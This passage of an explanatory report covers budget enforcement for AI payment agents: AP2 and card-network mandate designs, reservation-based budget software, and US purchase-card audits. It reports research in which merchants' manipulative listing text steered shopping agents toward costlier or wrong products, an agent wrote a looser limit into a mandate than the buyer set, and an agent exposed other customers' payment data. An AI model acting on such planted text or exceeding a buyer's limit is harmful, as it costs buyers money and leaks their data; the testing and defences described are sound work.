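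| Allowed payees | The merchant with a list | Three approved sellers |
| Execution date | The payment date with a range of dates | 1 to 31 March |
| Recurrence | The time since the last payment and the number of payments so far | On demand, up to 60 payments |
| Budget | All payments so far, plus this one, with a maximum | $1,000 |

If the recurrence setting is "monthly", the agent has to leave about a month between payments. The setting doesn't reset the budget each month. It suits a subscription, but it would block an agent that makes 50 purchases a month, which needs the "on demand" setting instead.

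The budget has no period, so it works like a card's lifetime limit. To give the agent $1,000 a month, the firm would sign a new mandate each month. This takes some effort, but it means a person must sign before each new budget starts.

The units could also cause an expensive mistake. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. The example for the budget is 1000.00, and the budget's definition doesn't specify cents or dollars. If the firm wrote its $1,000 budget as 100000, meaning cents, and the checker read that as dollars, the limit would be $100,000. Version 0.2 is early, and the working groups can fix this, but a firm that uses it now should test the limit with a payment that ought to fail.

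The budget rule is simple. Let S be the total of the agent's earlier payments under the mandate, a the amount of the new payment and B the budget. The checker may approve the payment only if

S + a ≤ B.

After approving a purchase, the checker adds its amount to the total spent. If the agent has spent $980 of its $1,000 limit, the checker approves a $20 purchase but rejects a $25 one.

Everything in this rule except S is in the mandates. The open mandate contains the budget and the closed one contains the price, but the open mandate is the same after $980 of spending as when the firm signed it. The signature can prove that the budget is $1,000 but not how much is left, so someone has to keep a running total outside the mandate.

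S counts the amounts in the closed mandates, so tips and other late card charges can still push the bill over the budget.

### One budget across several merchants

Suppose the firm signs an open payment mandate with the settings above. The agent buys a $400 software licence, $350 of data and $300 of cloud computing time, each from a different seller, for a total of $1,050. The result depends on whether the three checks use one shared running total or a separate one for each seller.

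| Payment | Total in that merchant's own record | Result | Shared total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 to the software seller | $400 | Approved | $400 | Approved |
| $350 to the data seller | $350 | Approved | $750 | Approved |
| $300 to the cloud provider | $300 | Approved | $1,050 | Refused |

With separate records, every payment follows the rule according to the records of the company that checks it, but the agent still overspends by $50. If m checkers keep separate totals, the agent can spend up to m × B, which is $3,000 for three merchants and $10,000 for ten.

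Issue 207 in AP2's public repository raises the question of who enforces the total across merchants. The budget rule requires tracking but doesn't assign it to any one company. The merchants' payment processors are a poor choice because each may see only the payments to its own merchants. The credential provider is a better choice because it has to check the payment mandate before it releases a token, so it sees every payment that draws on its credentials.

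This works as long as the agent uses only one credential provider. But a mandate can allow several payment methods, and AP2's example lists a card and an Indian UPI account. If separate providers supply them and don't share a running total, the agent can spend $1,000 through each.

AP2 generally doesn't yet handle shopping across several merchants well. If a checkout mandate lists specific items, the agent can't split them between two carts, because the designers haven't settled how to prevent duplicate orders. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover one agent passing its mandate to another. An earlier AP2 roadmap listed support for complex transactions with several merchants as a long-term goal.

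The firm can avoid the problem by signing a separate mandate for each seller. It could allow $400 for the software seller, $350 for the data seller and $250 for the cloud provider. The total can't exceed $1,000, and nobody needs a shared record. But the agent can't move unused money between sellers, so it couldn't buy the $300 of computing time even if it had bought nothing else that month.

Alternatively, the firm can pay for everything with one card and have the card's issuer enforce the $1,000 limit, since the issuer already adds up purchases across merchants. The mandates can then add conditions on the seller and the goods. This is probably the best arrangement for a small firm today, though it doesn't help if the firm's agents need several cards or also pay from a bank account.

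### EMVCo's proposal for a shared record

EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV specifications for card payments, has proposed a more general solution. On 1 September 2026, it released a draft framework for "Intent Services", a shared layer in which payment companies could register a buyer's instructions, look them up and manage them before, during and after a purchase (EMVCo, 2026). The draft focuses on instructions that last over time, such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, because companies may need a shared record of what has already happened.

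PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the first three purchases total $240, a fourth purchase of $70 exceeds the budget, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. A shared record that included the earlier $240 would reveal the problem, which can't be detected from the fourth payment alone.

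EMVCo plans for Intent Services to work alongside signed mandates. The signature would show that the buyer set the $300 limit, and the shared record would show how much of it the agent had used.

Like the firm's own ledger, a shared record can enforce a budget only if it reserves the money when it checks the budget. It also has to respond within the few seconds a card approval takes, and payment companies need a default for when it doesn't. Refusing by default would block good purchases at every merchant that used the service.

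EMVCo's announcement covers none of these points. It describes roles and data fields for registering and retrieving instructions, but it doesn't name a company that must refuse a purchase over the budget. It also doesn't include tools to identify an agent or mark a payment as coming from one, which EMVCo may develop later. Without that marking, an issuer might not know to look for a mandate. Nobody has to adopt Intent Services, and Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the draft as "by no means a final set of rules".

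The public consultation closed on 30 September. On 2 October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* still described the services as proposed. EMVCo had scheduled a meeting of its advisers in Hanoi for mid-October and a technical meeting in Vancouver for November, but it does not appear to have published a final specification by early December.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that an official from the US standards agency NIST told a FIDO conference the agency was also still looking for baseline requirements, including how to establish that a person has delegated authority to an agent. NIST had received about 650 responses to an earlier request for comments.

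### Mastercard, Visa and American Express

In March 2026, Mastercard and Google launched Verifiable Intent, a signed-mandate format that works with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a chain of three signatures for purchases made while the buyer is absent. The credential provider signs a record that identifies the buyer and is valid for about a year. The buyer then signs the conditions, which last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the details of one purchase, which expire after about five minutes. The card network receives the payment details, and the merchant receives the cart.

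The 30-day maximum suits a monthly budget, and a firm would have to sign 13 times to cover a full year. The agent's signature expires quickly, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one.

Software can check the amount, the payee and the merchant, but Verifiable Intent treats descriptions such as brand, colour and size as information only. In Mastercard's example, a buyer asks for "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". The network can enforce the $300 limit and the choice of shop, but it can't check the quality of the racket.

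Verifiable Intent has the same difficulty as AP2 with running totals. In *Verifiable Intent*, a proposal to extend the format, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) list budgets among the conditions that a checker can evaluate without outside information. That is true of a cap on one payment, but checking a cumulative budget requires knowing about earlier payments.

Their proposal addresses a related gap, which is that an agent can hold a valid mandate to pay from a wallet that no longer has enough money. They would have an outside party sign a fresh statement of facts such as the wallet's balance, and the checker would refuse the purchase without one. A signed statement of the remaining budget could work similarly if the signer also reserved the money. They also note that Verifiable Intent requires a checker to reject an open mandate if it contains a condition the checker doesn't recognize. Otherwise,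 a budget could go unenforced because a merchant's software was out of date.

Agent Pay is Mastercard's programme for card purchases by agents, and Agent Pay for Machines is its newer service for very small payments. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the company wants shopping agents to use tokens for the cards customers have chosen. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* reports that Mastercard planned to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay in the months after the launch. Once it does, the network could keep a total for all payments on one Mastercard card, but that total wouldn't include what the same agent spent on a Visa card.

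Visa Intelligent Commerce starts from a purchase instruction that the customer gives through an agent. *Intelligent Commerce* (2025), the developer guide from Visa's payment platform Cybersource, dates the pilot release to September 2025. Later revisions added passkeys, which let customers confirm their identity with a device instead of a password. Each instruction includes a maximum amount, and payments above it are declined. This limits each purchase but not the total spent under an instruction, unless Visa also adds up the payments.

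American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence in October 2026. The customer approves conditions such as the merchant and a maximum budget, and the agent receives a payment credential restricted to them. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* reports that the issuer learns these conditions before the agent buys anything, so it can use them when deciding whether to approve the purchase. American Express is both an issuer and a card network, which should make it easier to keep a single spending total for each customer. But ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that American Express's protection for customers may not cover instructions that nobody can verify, such as "best" or "really nice".

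If an agent can pay through more than one of these companies, the companies need to be able to read each other's mandates. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies began working on this in September. A common format would let Visa read a mandate that a customer created for Mastercard, but the format alone wouldn't show how much of the budget the agent had already spent through Mastercard.

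### What is in use

The table separates what each design provides for budgets from how far it had got by late 2026.

| Design | Provision for spending limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | A checker must refuse a payment that would take the total over the budget | Published specification with sample code |
| Verifiable Intent, version 0.1 | Conditions on the amount and the budget | Draft with a reference implementation |
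| EMVCo's Intent Services | A shared record for cumulative budgets and recurring purchases | Draft, with public comments closed |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | An amount above which a payment fails | Pilot release in 2025, with wider testing in 2026 |
| American Express Intent Intelligence | A maximum budget that reaches the issuer before the purchase | Published framework, with no live integrations in October |

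A specification's requirements bind only the companies that adopt it. A merchant that hasn't implemented AP2 has no duty to ask for a mandate, and one that claims to follow AP2 may have made mistakes in its software.

Visa has the largest test programme of the five. In November, Visa (2026) opened it to merchants and their payment companies. More than 140 of them joined the more than 175 issuers in 45 markets that were already testing agents' purchases on their own cards. In Asia-Pacific, the issuers' phase began in April in what Vietnam Investment Review's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale AI commerce in Asia-Pacific* calls a controlled, production-grade environment. These figures count companies taking part in tests, so they are a poor guide to how many customers can use an enforced budget.

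Agents have made real payments through existing card systems. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that Worldline, a European payments company, completed live purchases by agents in several countries in the summer of 2026. In a pilot with Visa, agents for the business payments company Billtrust paid approved invoices through suppliers' websites. Neither account describes an agent trying to exceed a signed budget, at one merchant or across several.

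## Experiments with budget software and shopping agents

Card limits and signed mandates both depend on software that counts an agent's spending correctly and refuses payments that break the rules. In 2026 several teams designed such software, and some tested it in simulations. Other teams tested what a shopping agent buys when a merchant tries to mislead it.

### Budgets given only in words

One of AP2's sample agents gets the buyer's price only from text that the model reads. It serves buyers who are present at checkout and leaves the spending conditions in its mandates blank.

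Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested how well 27 models from six organizations keep to a listed price. In 24 scenarios, a merchant tried to charge $401.35 for a product listed at $349. The higher price reached the cart 534 times, or about 82% of runs if every model ran every scenario once. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that told the user about such changes.

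A spending limit stated in words can also change when an agent writes it into a signed mandate. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, built their own AP2 systems for testing because no complete public one existed. In one demonstration, a buyer asked for a camera at no more than $50. The agent drafted a mandate with a maximum of $80, the buyer approved it, and the merchant could charge $80 without breaking any signed condition. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary software show the buyer the exact maximum and reject one above the buyer's own limit. The software can reject the $80 maximum only if it has the original $50 as a number, so a firm should enter its own budget in a form rather than leave the agent to translate it.

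Both results involve dishonest merchants. They don't measure how accurately an agent tracks its own spending over a month of honest purchases, where the size of a mistake can matter more than its frequency. An agent that forgets one purchase in 20 would overspend a $1,000 budget by about $50. If it did so every other month, it would cost the firm about $25 a month on average. An agent that kept to its budget in 99 months out of 100, but ran up the whole $50,000 credit line in the remaining month, would cost the firm $490 a month on average. A test that recorded only how often agents overspend would rank the second agent far above the first.

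### A budget enforced by software

In *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026), software outside the model tracks spending. As in x402, a program must pay before it receives the data it requests, here $10 per request. The payment software refuses any payment above $10 and any that would take the day's spending above $100. Otherwise it records the payment and issues a token, which the program can exchange for the data once. The payments imitate India's UPI, but no bank took part, and a script made the requests instead of an AI model.

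The team compared free access, payment without a budget, and payment with the budget. It ran each version through six scenarios twice. The table shows the two paid versions. Its dollar figures match one run of each scenario at $10 a request.

| Scenario | Requests | Spending without the budget | Spending with the budget | Success rate with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 20 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
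| Overspending | 15 | $150 | $100 | 66.7% |
| Reused token | 10 | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Invalid token | 10 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Token used after a short wait | 5 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| Repeated payment request | 5 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| Total spending, or average rate | 65 | $550 | $400 | 52.8% |

The budget saved $150, or 27.3%, by refusing the last ten requests in the first scenario and the last five in the second. Because the researchers chose both the budget and the number of requests, they determined the saving. With the same requests, a $50 budget would have cut spending by 55%, and a $200 budget wouldn't have cut it at all. The experiment is good evidence that the software can add up payments and stop at a set limit, but it doesn't show how much a budget would save a firm.

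The refused requests were not necessarily bad, either. The ten refused in the first scenario were part of what the researchers call normal use. If each refusal cost $30, as in the earlier example, the budget would have saved $100 in that scenario but caused $300 in losses.

The 52.8% is the plain average of the six rates in the last column, though Uddin and colleagues describe it as the success rate for legitimate requests. Two of the six rates come from attacks with reused or invalid tokens, where zero is the right result. The other four average 79%.

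The software was fast enough for a card payment. With the budget, a request in normal use took 87 milliseconds on average, well within the two seconds that Stripe gives a customer's server to respond. The average was higher without the budget, at 107 milliseconds, probably because requests that the budget refuses finish early.

Uddin and colleagues report no test with simultaneous requests, and their design appears to have a gap there. APEX calculates the day's spending from completed payments and checks that total before recording the new payment. If 20 requests arrived together at the start of the day, all 20 could be checked against a total of zero, and the agent could spend $200. They argue that spending can't exceed the budget under any sequence of requests, but this is true only if the software finishes each request before checking the next.

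### Reserving money before a payment

To close this gap, the software has to count money that it has promised but not yet paid. Let B be the budget, S the money spent so far, H the money held for payments in progress, and a the amount of a new request. The software then follows these steps:

1. Lock the budget record, so that no other request can read or change it.
2. Check whether S + H + a ≤ B. If not, refuse the request and unlock the record.
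3. If the request fits, add a to H, unlock the record, and send the payment.
4. When the payment completes, subtract a from H and add the final charge to S.
5. If the payment has definitely failed, subtract a from H. If nobody knows what happened to it, leave H alone.

The lock combines the check and the hold into a single step, as in the firm's own ledger. It lasts only as long as an addition and a comparison take, so other requests barely wait.

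In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) give an example with larger sums. They are executives at ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services, and their paper describes the company's design. A procurement agent may spend up to $5,000 per purchase and $25,000 a month. With $5,000 left for the month, it makes two $4,000 requests at the same moment. The table compares what happens with and without reservation.

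| | Counting completed payments only | Reserving first |
|---|---|---|
| First request | $20,000 + $4,000 = $24,000, so approved | $20,000 + $0 + $4,000 = $24,000, so approved and $4,000 held |
| Second request | $20,000 + $4,000 = $24,000, so approved | $20,000 + $4,000 + $4,000 = $28,000, so refused |
| Total for the month | $28,000 | $24,000 |

Without reservation the agent overspends by $3,000, although each request on its own is within both limits.

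A lost reply needs as much care as a simultaneous request, because a payment may have gone through even if the agent's software receives no reply. Blackburn and colleagues treat the payment's outcome as unknown and have the software check whether it went through before sending anything again. Releasing the hold after a timeout would let the agent spend the same $4,000 twice.

#### The eight checks in AESP

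Wang (2026), in *AESP*, places reservation at the end of a longer series of checks for agents that pay from digital wallets. When an agent asks for a payment, the software goes through these questions in order:

1. Is the amount within the limit for one payment?
2. Is it within permitted hours?
3. Is the recipient on the approved list?
4. Is the blockchain on the approved list?
5. Is the type of operation on the approved list?
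6. If the owner wants to review the agent's first payment, has the agent already made one successfully?
7. Will the wallet keep its minimum balance?
8. Do the daily, weekly and monthly totals, including money already on hold, leave room for this payment?

The software runs the last check and reserves part of the budget in a single step. Because this step comes last, a request that breaks one of the first seven rules never ties up any of the budget. If a request fails, the software asks the owner, who has 30 minutes to respond by default.

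Wang does not release the hold on a payment once the software has signed it. The amount counts as spent even if the payment never appears on the blockchain, because the agent could still send it later. An agent that abandons a signed $400 payment therefore loses $400 of its monthly budget. This is inconvenient for an honest agent, but releasing the money would let a faulty one collect signed payments and send them all at once.

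AESP also covers agents that create helper agents. The software sets a helper's limits from its parent's remaining budget and deducts the helper's spending from the parent's budget too. An agent with $1,000 therefore can't get $10,000 by creating ten helpers, though it might by creating ten cards with separate limits.

Some settings could still surprise an owner. If an agent has several policies, the software approves a payment that any one of them allows. An agent with an everyday limit of $1,000 a month and an emergency limit of $5,000 can therefore spend up to $5,000 whenever the emergency policy's other conditions are met. AESP also keeps a separate budget for each currency, so a limit of $1,000 in each of two dollar stablecoins allows $2,000 in total.

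The two designs differ in when they hold money for a payment that needs a person's approval. Blackburn and colleagues hold it before the owner is asked, while Wang describes holding it after the owner approves. If the example firm held $400 for a software licence while its owner slept, up to 20 ordinary $20 purchases might fail in the meantime. If it held the money only after approval, the owner could approve the licence in the morning and find the money already spent. For an agent that makes many small purchases, holding the money after approval is probably better, since a person can approve a licence again more easily than an agent can redo a night's work.

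#### Allowances and unfinished payments in TrustBound

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reserves money for whole tasks, and each task must claim its spending allowance before any work starts. Suppose a business sets aside $500 for a trip, and the agent that books the hotel claims $300. If the business then withdraws that allowance, the $300 stays reserved, because the agent may already have sent a payment that hasn't finished. If the business withdraws an allowance that no task has claimed, the money becomes available again. TrustBound has no automatic way to return claimed money that the agent never spent, so the business could be left with $200 for the rest of the trip.

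Most of the paper concerns the question behind this rule, which is how a business can know that a stopped agent's earlier payments are over. Let J be the list of payments the service has recorded, R the payments that could still happen, and E the payments that have happened. The service records every payment before it gives permission for it, so every payment in R or E is also in J:

R ∪ E ⊆ J.

To close the books, the service first stops adding payments to J and stops granting permissions, so the list of payments to resolve is final. It then waits until each payment has either gone through or become impossible. At that point R is empty, so E can't grow. If the payment provider also reports truthfully on every payment in J, the service knows which ones happened.

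Nandi and colleagues proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They also removed eight of the proof's premises one at a time, and Lean rejected every altered version, so the proof needs all eight. The theorem is about the number of payments, not their dollar amounts. It doesn't cover partial charges or refunds. It also doesn't cover the spending allowances, which the researchers only tested.

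Their other tests used a simulated payment provider. Scripted clients asked for the same approved payment up to three times in each of 40 cases, and the service never tried to collect it more than once. This would stop an agent that repeats one approved order, but not one that keeps placing new orders. Tests with several workers at once revealed a fault in the first version that a test sending one request at a time would have missed. When an old status report arrived after a newer one, the service recorded a conflict it could never resolve. This happened six times before the team fixed it.

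TrustBound also illustrates why a limit needs to cover every way the agent can pay. In each of two simulated runs, the agent's known payments totaled $2.00, but in one run another payment of $1.00 bypassed the service. The service's records were identical in both runs, so checking the running total more carefully would not have revealed the extra payment.

#### What each team has established

| System | Proved | Tested | Assumed or only proposed |
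|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | An argument on paper that assumes the budget check works | Refusals at the $100 limit, and blocking of reused and invalid tokens | Simultaneous requests and real payments |
| AESP | Nothing | 208 software tests, which cover all eight checks | A target for blocking bad requests, and an agent that can't reach the signing key another way |
| TrustBound | When earlier payments can no longer happen, and which ones did | Spending allowances, repeated requests and simultaneous workers | Truthful reports from a real provider, and no way to pay outside the service |
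| Provable Authority | Nothing | No reported tests | The whole design, including reservation |

AESP is meant to block at least 90% of unauthorized requests while stopping or questioning no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Wang has designed an experiment to test this with 1,000 bad requests and 500 legitimate ones but has not reported results. About 950 of the bad requests are designed to break one of the eight rules, so software that applied the rules correctly would easily meet the target. The remaining 50 or so are more interesting because the rules permit each one individually, and they are harmful only as a sequence.

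Reservation is an old technique, and its logic is simple enough to trust. There is weaker evidence that a particular product applies it to every payment and keeps working when messages arrive late or out of order. A firm can test part of this by setting a $20 limit on a test account and sending several $20 requests at once.

### Purchases that pass every check and buy the wrong thing

Budget software that works perfectly would still approve a $20 payment for the wrong dataset if the payment were within the limit. Researchers who tested AP2 found that merchants can often get a shopping agent to buy the wrong product through the text of their listings, which the agent reads before it chooses.

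Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, ran a small early test in which an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for basketball shoes for outdoor use. The agent never put an irrelevant product first when the listings were honest. When a listing contained misleading text, it ranked the dishonest merchant's product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the request. The signed records were valid throughout. The test covered only one model and one shopping task, so it can't establish a general rate.

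Louck and colleagues tested the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use. In 56% of 50 trials, a merchant's text produced a cart that didn't match what the buyer had seen. In 73.3% of 90 trials, it led the agent to choose a more expensive product when a cheaper one already met the request. The researchers had improved the text for the first test over three rounds, starting from a success rate of 14%, so these rates describe a merchant who puts some effort into deceiving agents.

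How often the agent chose the costlier product varied widely between models. The rate was between 23.3% and 73.3% for 17 Google models, 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Using a larger or newer model didn't reliably lower it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, chose the costlier product 67.1% of the time. The sample agent's default model had a rate of 23.3%, while its successor had a rate of 73.3%. A firm that relies on its model's judgment would have to repeat the test with every update.

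The problem also occurs outside AP2. In two unrelated systems for shopping agents, misleading text changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 trials in one and 29 of 30 in the other. Without the text, the agent never made that choice. Google's consumer assistant recommended the more expensive product in 12 of 12 trials with the most effective text, and in none of 12 without it.

#### AP2's reply

AP2's designers don't claim to prevent this. They rely on the conditions in the mandates to keep the worst-case damage "strictly bounded", according to their security document as quoted by Louck and colleagues. If the example firm signs a mandate with a $1,000 budget and three approved sellers, a misled agent can waste at most $1,000, and only with those sellers.

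This is a reasonable aim for a payment system, and the tests partly support it. Louck and colleagues ran faulty carts from their trials with 27 models through AP2's own checks for amounts and payees, then examined what their proposed defence would add.

| Fault in the cart | Number of carts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum of $349 stopped all of them |
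| Payment directed to another payee | 634 | A list of approved payees stopped all of them |
| Extra item, with no change in the total | 597 | The maximum stopped none, but comparing the cart with the listing revealed the item |
| More expensive product than necessary | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous one did not |

A cap on the amount works well when the buyer knows the right price. But an agent given $500 to find a suitable printer can make many bad choices without exceeding the cap. The cap also applies only if someone fills in the conditions, and AP2's sample agent for buyers at checkout leaves them blank. AP2's software treats an empty list of conditions as satisfied by any purchase.

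Even under a strict budget, a misled agent can overpay on individual purchases, leaving money for fewer of them. Suppose every seller misled the agent at the 73.3% rate, and the costlier items cost $24 instead of $20. The average purchase would cost about $22.93, so the firm's $1,000 monthly budget would cover 43 purchases instead of 50, while the card statement would still show spending on budget.

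#### A proposed defence

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which uses ordinary software to run checks between the agent and the payment. It compares the items, prices, quantities and payee in the cart with those in the listing the merchant displayed. In their tests, this comparison rejected every kind of altered cart and no legitimate ones. It runs on a laptop and doesn't need another AI model.

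The comparison can't help when the agent picks the wrong product at its correct price. In one test, it correctly accepted all 68 such carts because they matched the listing. For these cases, A-VIP asks the buyer to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also flagged all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the buyer hadn't stated a budget. The rule detects only the higher price, so the buyer has to work out whether somebody has misled the agent. A buyer who sees many of these requests may start approving them without reading them.

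Stating a budget removed the unnecessary questions in all eight legitimate cases where a budget was given. Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget makes the defence less annoying without weakening it. That seems too optimistic when the budget is generous. If a buyer allows $100 and a merchant steers the agent from a $60 product to a $90 one, an agent that treats the budget as permission will not ask the buyer to confirm. Louck and colleagues also state that generous budgets leave such cases to the confirmation rule, so the design needs to specify whether the budget counts as permission or the confirmation rule still applies.

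A-VIP's third layer, which scans merchants' text for signs of manipulation, wrongly flagged 12% of harmless cases in a demanding test. At that rate, the example firm would have six purchases wrongly flagged each month, worth $180 at $30 each. That is nearly as much as the $200 it would lose if a fifth of its budget went on useless purchases.

Aviv and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AP2 from a wider survey. They list 48 threats to version 0.2 and rate eight as high in at least one type of system, assuming no added protections. Their demonstrations cover all eight. In their view, valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the buyer wanted, because the agent's information can be wrong before anybody signs.

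### Harms that no sum of money measures

An agent can do damage before it tries to pay. Louck and colleagues got AP2's sample agent to look up another customer's saved payment methods in 90% of 50 trials. Debi and colleagues saw similar exposure of other customers' data in two of ten trials. The lookup happens before the agent has a cart, so no mandate or card limit applies to it, and even a budget of zero wouldn't have prevented it. The company behind AP2 accepted Louck and colleagues' finding as a bug of moderate severity.

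Purchases can also cause harm together that none would cause alone. Zhang and colleagues count misuse under valid authorization among the unsolved problems of agent payments. The simplest form is financial. Wang's planned experiment includes about 50 permitted requests, some of which use up a day's allowance within minutes. A velocity limit would slow these down, but it wouldn't stop an agent from buying 50 anonymous medical datasets for $20 each and combining them in a way that identifies individual patients. The firm would have spent exactly $1,000, with approved sellers and in the right category. A $500 budget would still allow 25 datasets, which might be enough to identify the same people.

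*Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes market manipulation and breaches of regulation in its survey of threats. Agents acting together could move a price even if each kept to its own budget. A $20 payment to a company under sanctions may break the law just as a $20,000 payment does. Rules about who may receive money help with sanctions, and Blackburn and colleagues would hold a payment when the recipient's name resembles one on a sanctions list. Detecting coordinated trading requires comparing the purchases of many buyers, which no single buyer's card issuer is well placed to do.

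Payment controls don't cover free accounts. Suppose the agent finds a website that will clean up a customer list at no charge. It opens an account with the firm's email address, accepts the terms, and uploads 10,000 customer records. The issuer receives no payment request to approve or refuse, and the bookkeeper sees no charge on the monthly statement. If the account also has permission to read the firm's files, the website may keep that access long after the agent finishes its task. The firm can prevent this only by controlling what the agent may open, share and agree to, for example by denying it access to customer records and requiring a person to approve new accounts.

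## Records of human card users: purchase-card audits and blocked categories

Auditors have often checked how employees use payment cards, and the US federal government publishes some of the fullest records. Its agencies have used purchase cards since the late 1980s, and in fiscal year 2014 they made 19.5 million purchases worth over $17 billion. Their employees work under controls that the example firm might also use: a limit on each purchase, a list of allowed merchant categories, and a monthly check by another person.

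### How the cards work

Each government card has a per-purchase limit. At the US National Archives (NARA), it was $3,500 for most cardholders in fiscal year 2024, according to the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA’s Purchase Card Program* (2025). Federal rules also let cardholders buy without comparing quotes if the purchase is below a set threshold and the price seems reasonable. For purchases above the threshold, they normally have to seek competing offers. The threshold was $2,500 in 2006 and $3,000 in 2014.

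The bank also checks the merchant category code. The Archives keeps a standard list of codes, which includes booksellers, and the bank rejects purchases from merchants with any other code unless the agency has added that code to the cardholder's account.

In the later monthly check, the cardholder compares the statement with the receipts, according to GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017). An approving official, often the cardholder's supervisor, then decides whether the agency needed the purchases and gives final approval.

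### What auditors found

For *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), GAO auditors drew two random samples of 96 purchases each from the year to June 2006, one from all purchases over $50 and the other from only those over $2,500. They asked agencies to prove that someone had properly authorized each purchase and that a person other than the cardholder had received the goods. They estimated that 41% of purchases over $50 and 48% of those over $2,500 failed at least one of these tests. Because the samples were small, each estimate could be off by about 10 percentage points.

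The General Services Administration, which runs the card programme, objected that these rates made the programme look worse than it was. A purchase failed if the agency couldn't produce the paperwork, even if the agency needed the goods. GAO replied that without authorization, nobody can be confident that a purchase was legitimate. Missing records do weaken later review, but the 41% failure rate doesn't measure how many purchases were bad, and GAO said its work couldn't establish that.

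In 2017, GAO tested a random sample of 300 purchases of up to $3,000 and estimated that 22% had incomplete records but only 2% were improper. The sample contained five improper purchases: a $2 charge that an official approved by mistake, a split purchase, some uniform items that the wrong person bought, and two purchases with no records at all. GAO couldn't rule out fraud in the two without records, but it found none in the other three. At these rates, 11 of the example firm's 50 monthly purchases would have incomplete records and one would be improper.

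Other auditors have looked only at purchases that seemed risky. Inspectors general at 20 agencies checked about 1,200 such purchases from the six months ending in March 2017, according to FEDweek's *IG Council Calls for Tighter Controls Over Purchase Cards*. An accounting firm hired by the Archives' inspector general tested 49 of the 11,153 purchases cardholders made in fiscal year 2024.

| Review | Purchases tested | How auditors chose them | Result |
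|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2008 | 96 over $50 | At random | 41% lacked proper authorization or independent receipt |
| GAO, 2008 | 96 over $2,500 | At random | 48% lacked proper authorization or independent receipt |
| GAO, 2017 | 300 of up to $3,000 | At random within three groups of agencies | 22% had incomplete records and 2% were improper |
| 20 agencies, reported by FEDweek | About 1,200 | From the purchases with the highest risk | 501 didn't comply with the rules, but auditors found no fraud |
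| NARA Office of Inspector General, 2025 | 49 | From high-risk purchases | 19 of 24 category exceptions lacked enough justification, and there were 25 other problems |

The results for high-risk purchases don't apply to ordinary ones. The fall from 41% to 22% also doesn't prove that agencies improved, because GAO ran different tests on different kinds of purchase. In both reviews, GAO checked whether someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. The failure rate on that test was 34% in 2008 and 28% in 2017, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

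These audits also can't show how much money the limits saved, since no agency ran cards without limits for comparison. They are better evidence about the monthly check.

### Approvals that catch nothing

Some of the frauds that GAO described in 2008 had passed the monthly check many times. A postmaster put more than 15 charges from online dating services, totaling over $1,100, on his government card. They were the only charges on his statements during the audit period, yet the Postal Service authorized and paid every one. At about $70 each, they would have passed almost any limit on amounts. A category block could have stopped them, because dating services have their own code.

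In another case, a subcontractor that fitted tires charged a Department of Agriculture card 91 times over nine months, for a total of $115,000. Neither the cardholder nor the approving official noticed the improper charges until March 2006. The bank allowed only 60 days to dispute a charge, so the cardholder could recover just $39,000. If someone had read the first statement carefully, the department could have disputed those charges in time and cancelled the card before most of the later ones were made.

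The largest fraud lasted six years. A Forest Service employee used a purchase card account to write roughly 180 cheques, worth $642,000 in total, to a partner who shared the employee's bank account. The employee was also a coordinator of the agency's card programme, which left too much control with one person. The agency found out only when a whistleblower contacted the inspector general.

The cheques averaged about $3,600 each and $8,900 a month. Even a limit of $5,000 a month would have allowed up to $360,000 over the 72 months, so a monthly limit still needs to be backed by a reviewer who eventually notices improper payments.

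Reviewers are often late as well. In 2017 GAO found that officials had approved several purchases only after auditors asked for proof of approval. At the Archives, the bank closes each monthly statement automatically on a set date. Two sampled purchases, for $7,076.92 and $4,685.05, were on statements that nobody had approved by then. The example firm could instead have the agent's card lock if nobody approves the statement on time.

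Marshall (2025), in *DOE officials misusing government credit cards for personal expenses*, reports that auditors identified 149 suspect transactions by 32 people with Department of Energy travel cards, and that supervisors often did nothing when they learned of the misuse. Inspectors general also don't audit every agency's cards each year. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General did no audit or review of the agency's purchase or travel cards in fiscal year 2025, according to its *OIG Report to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

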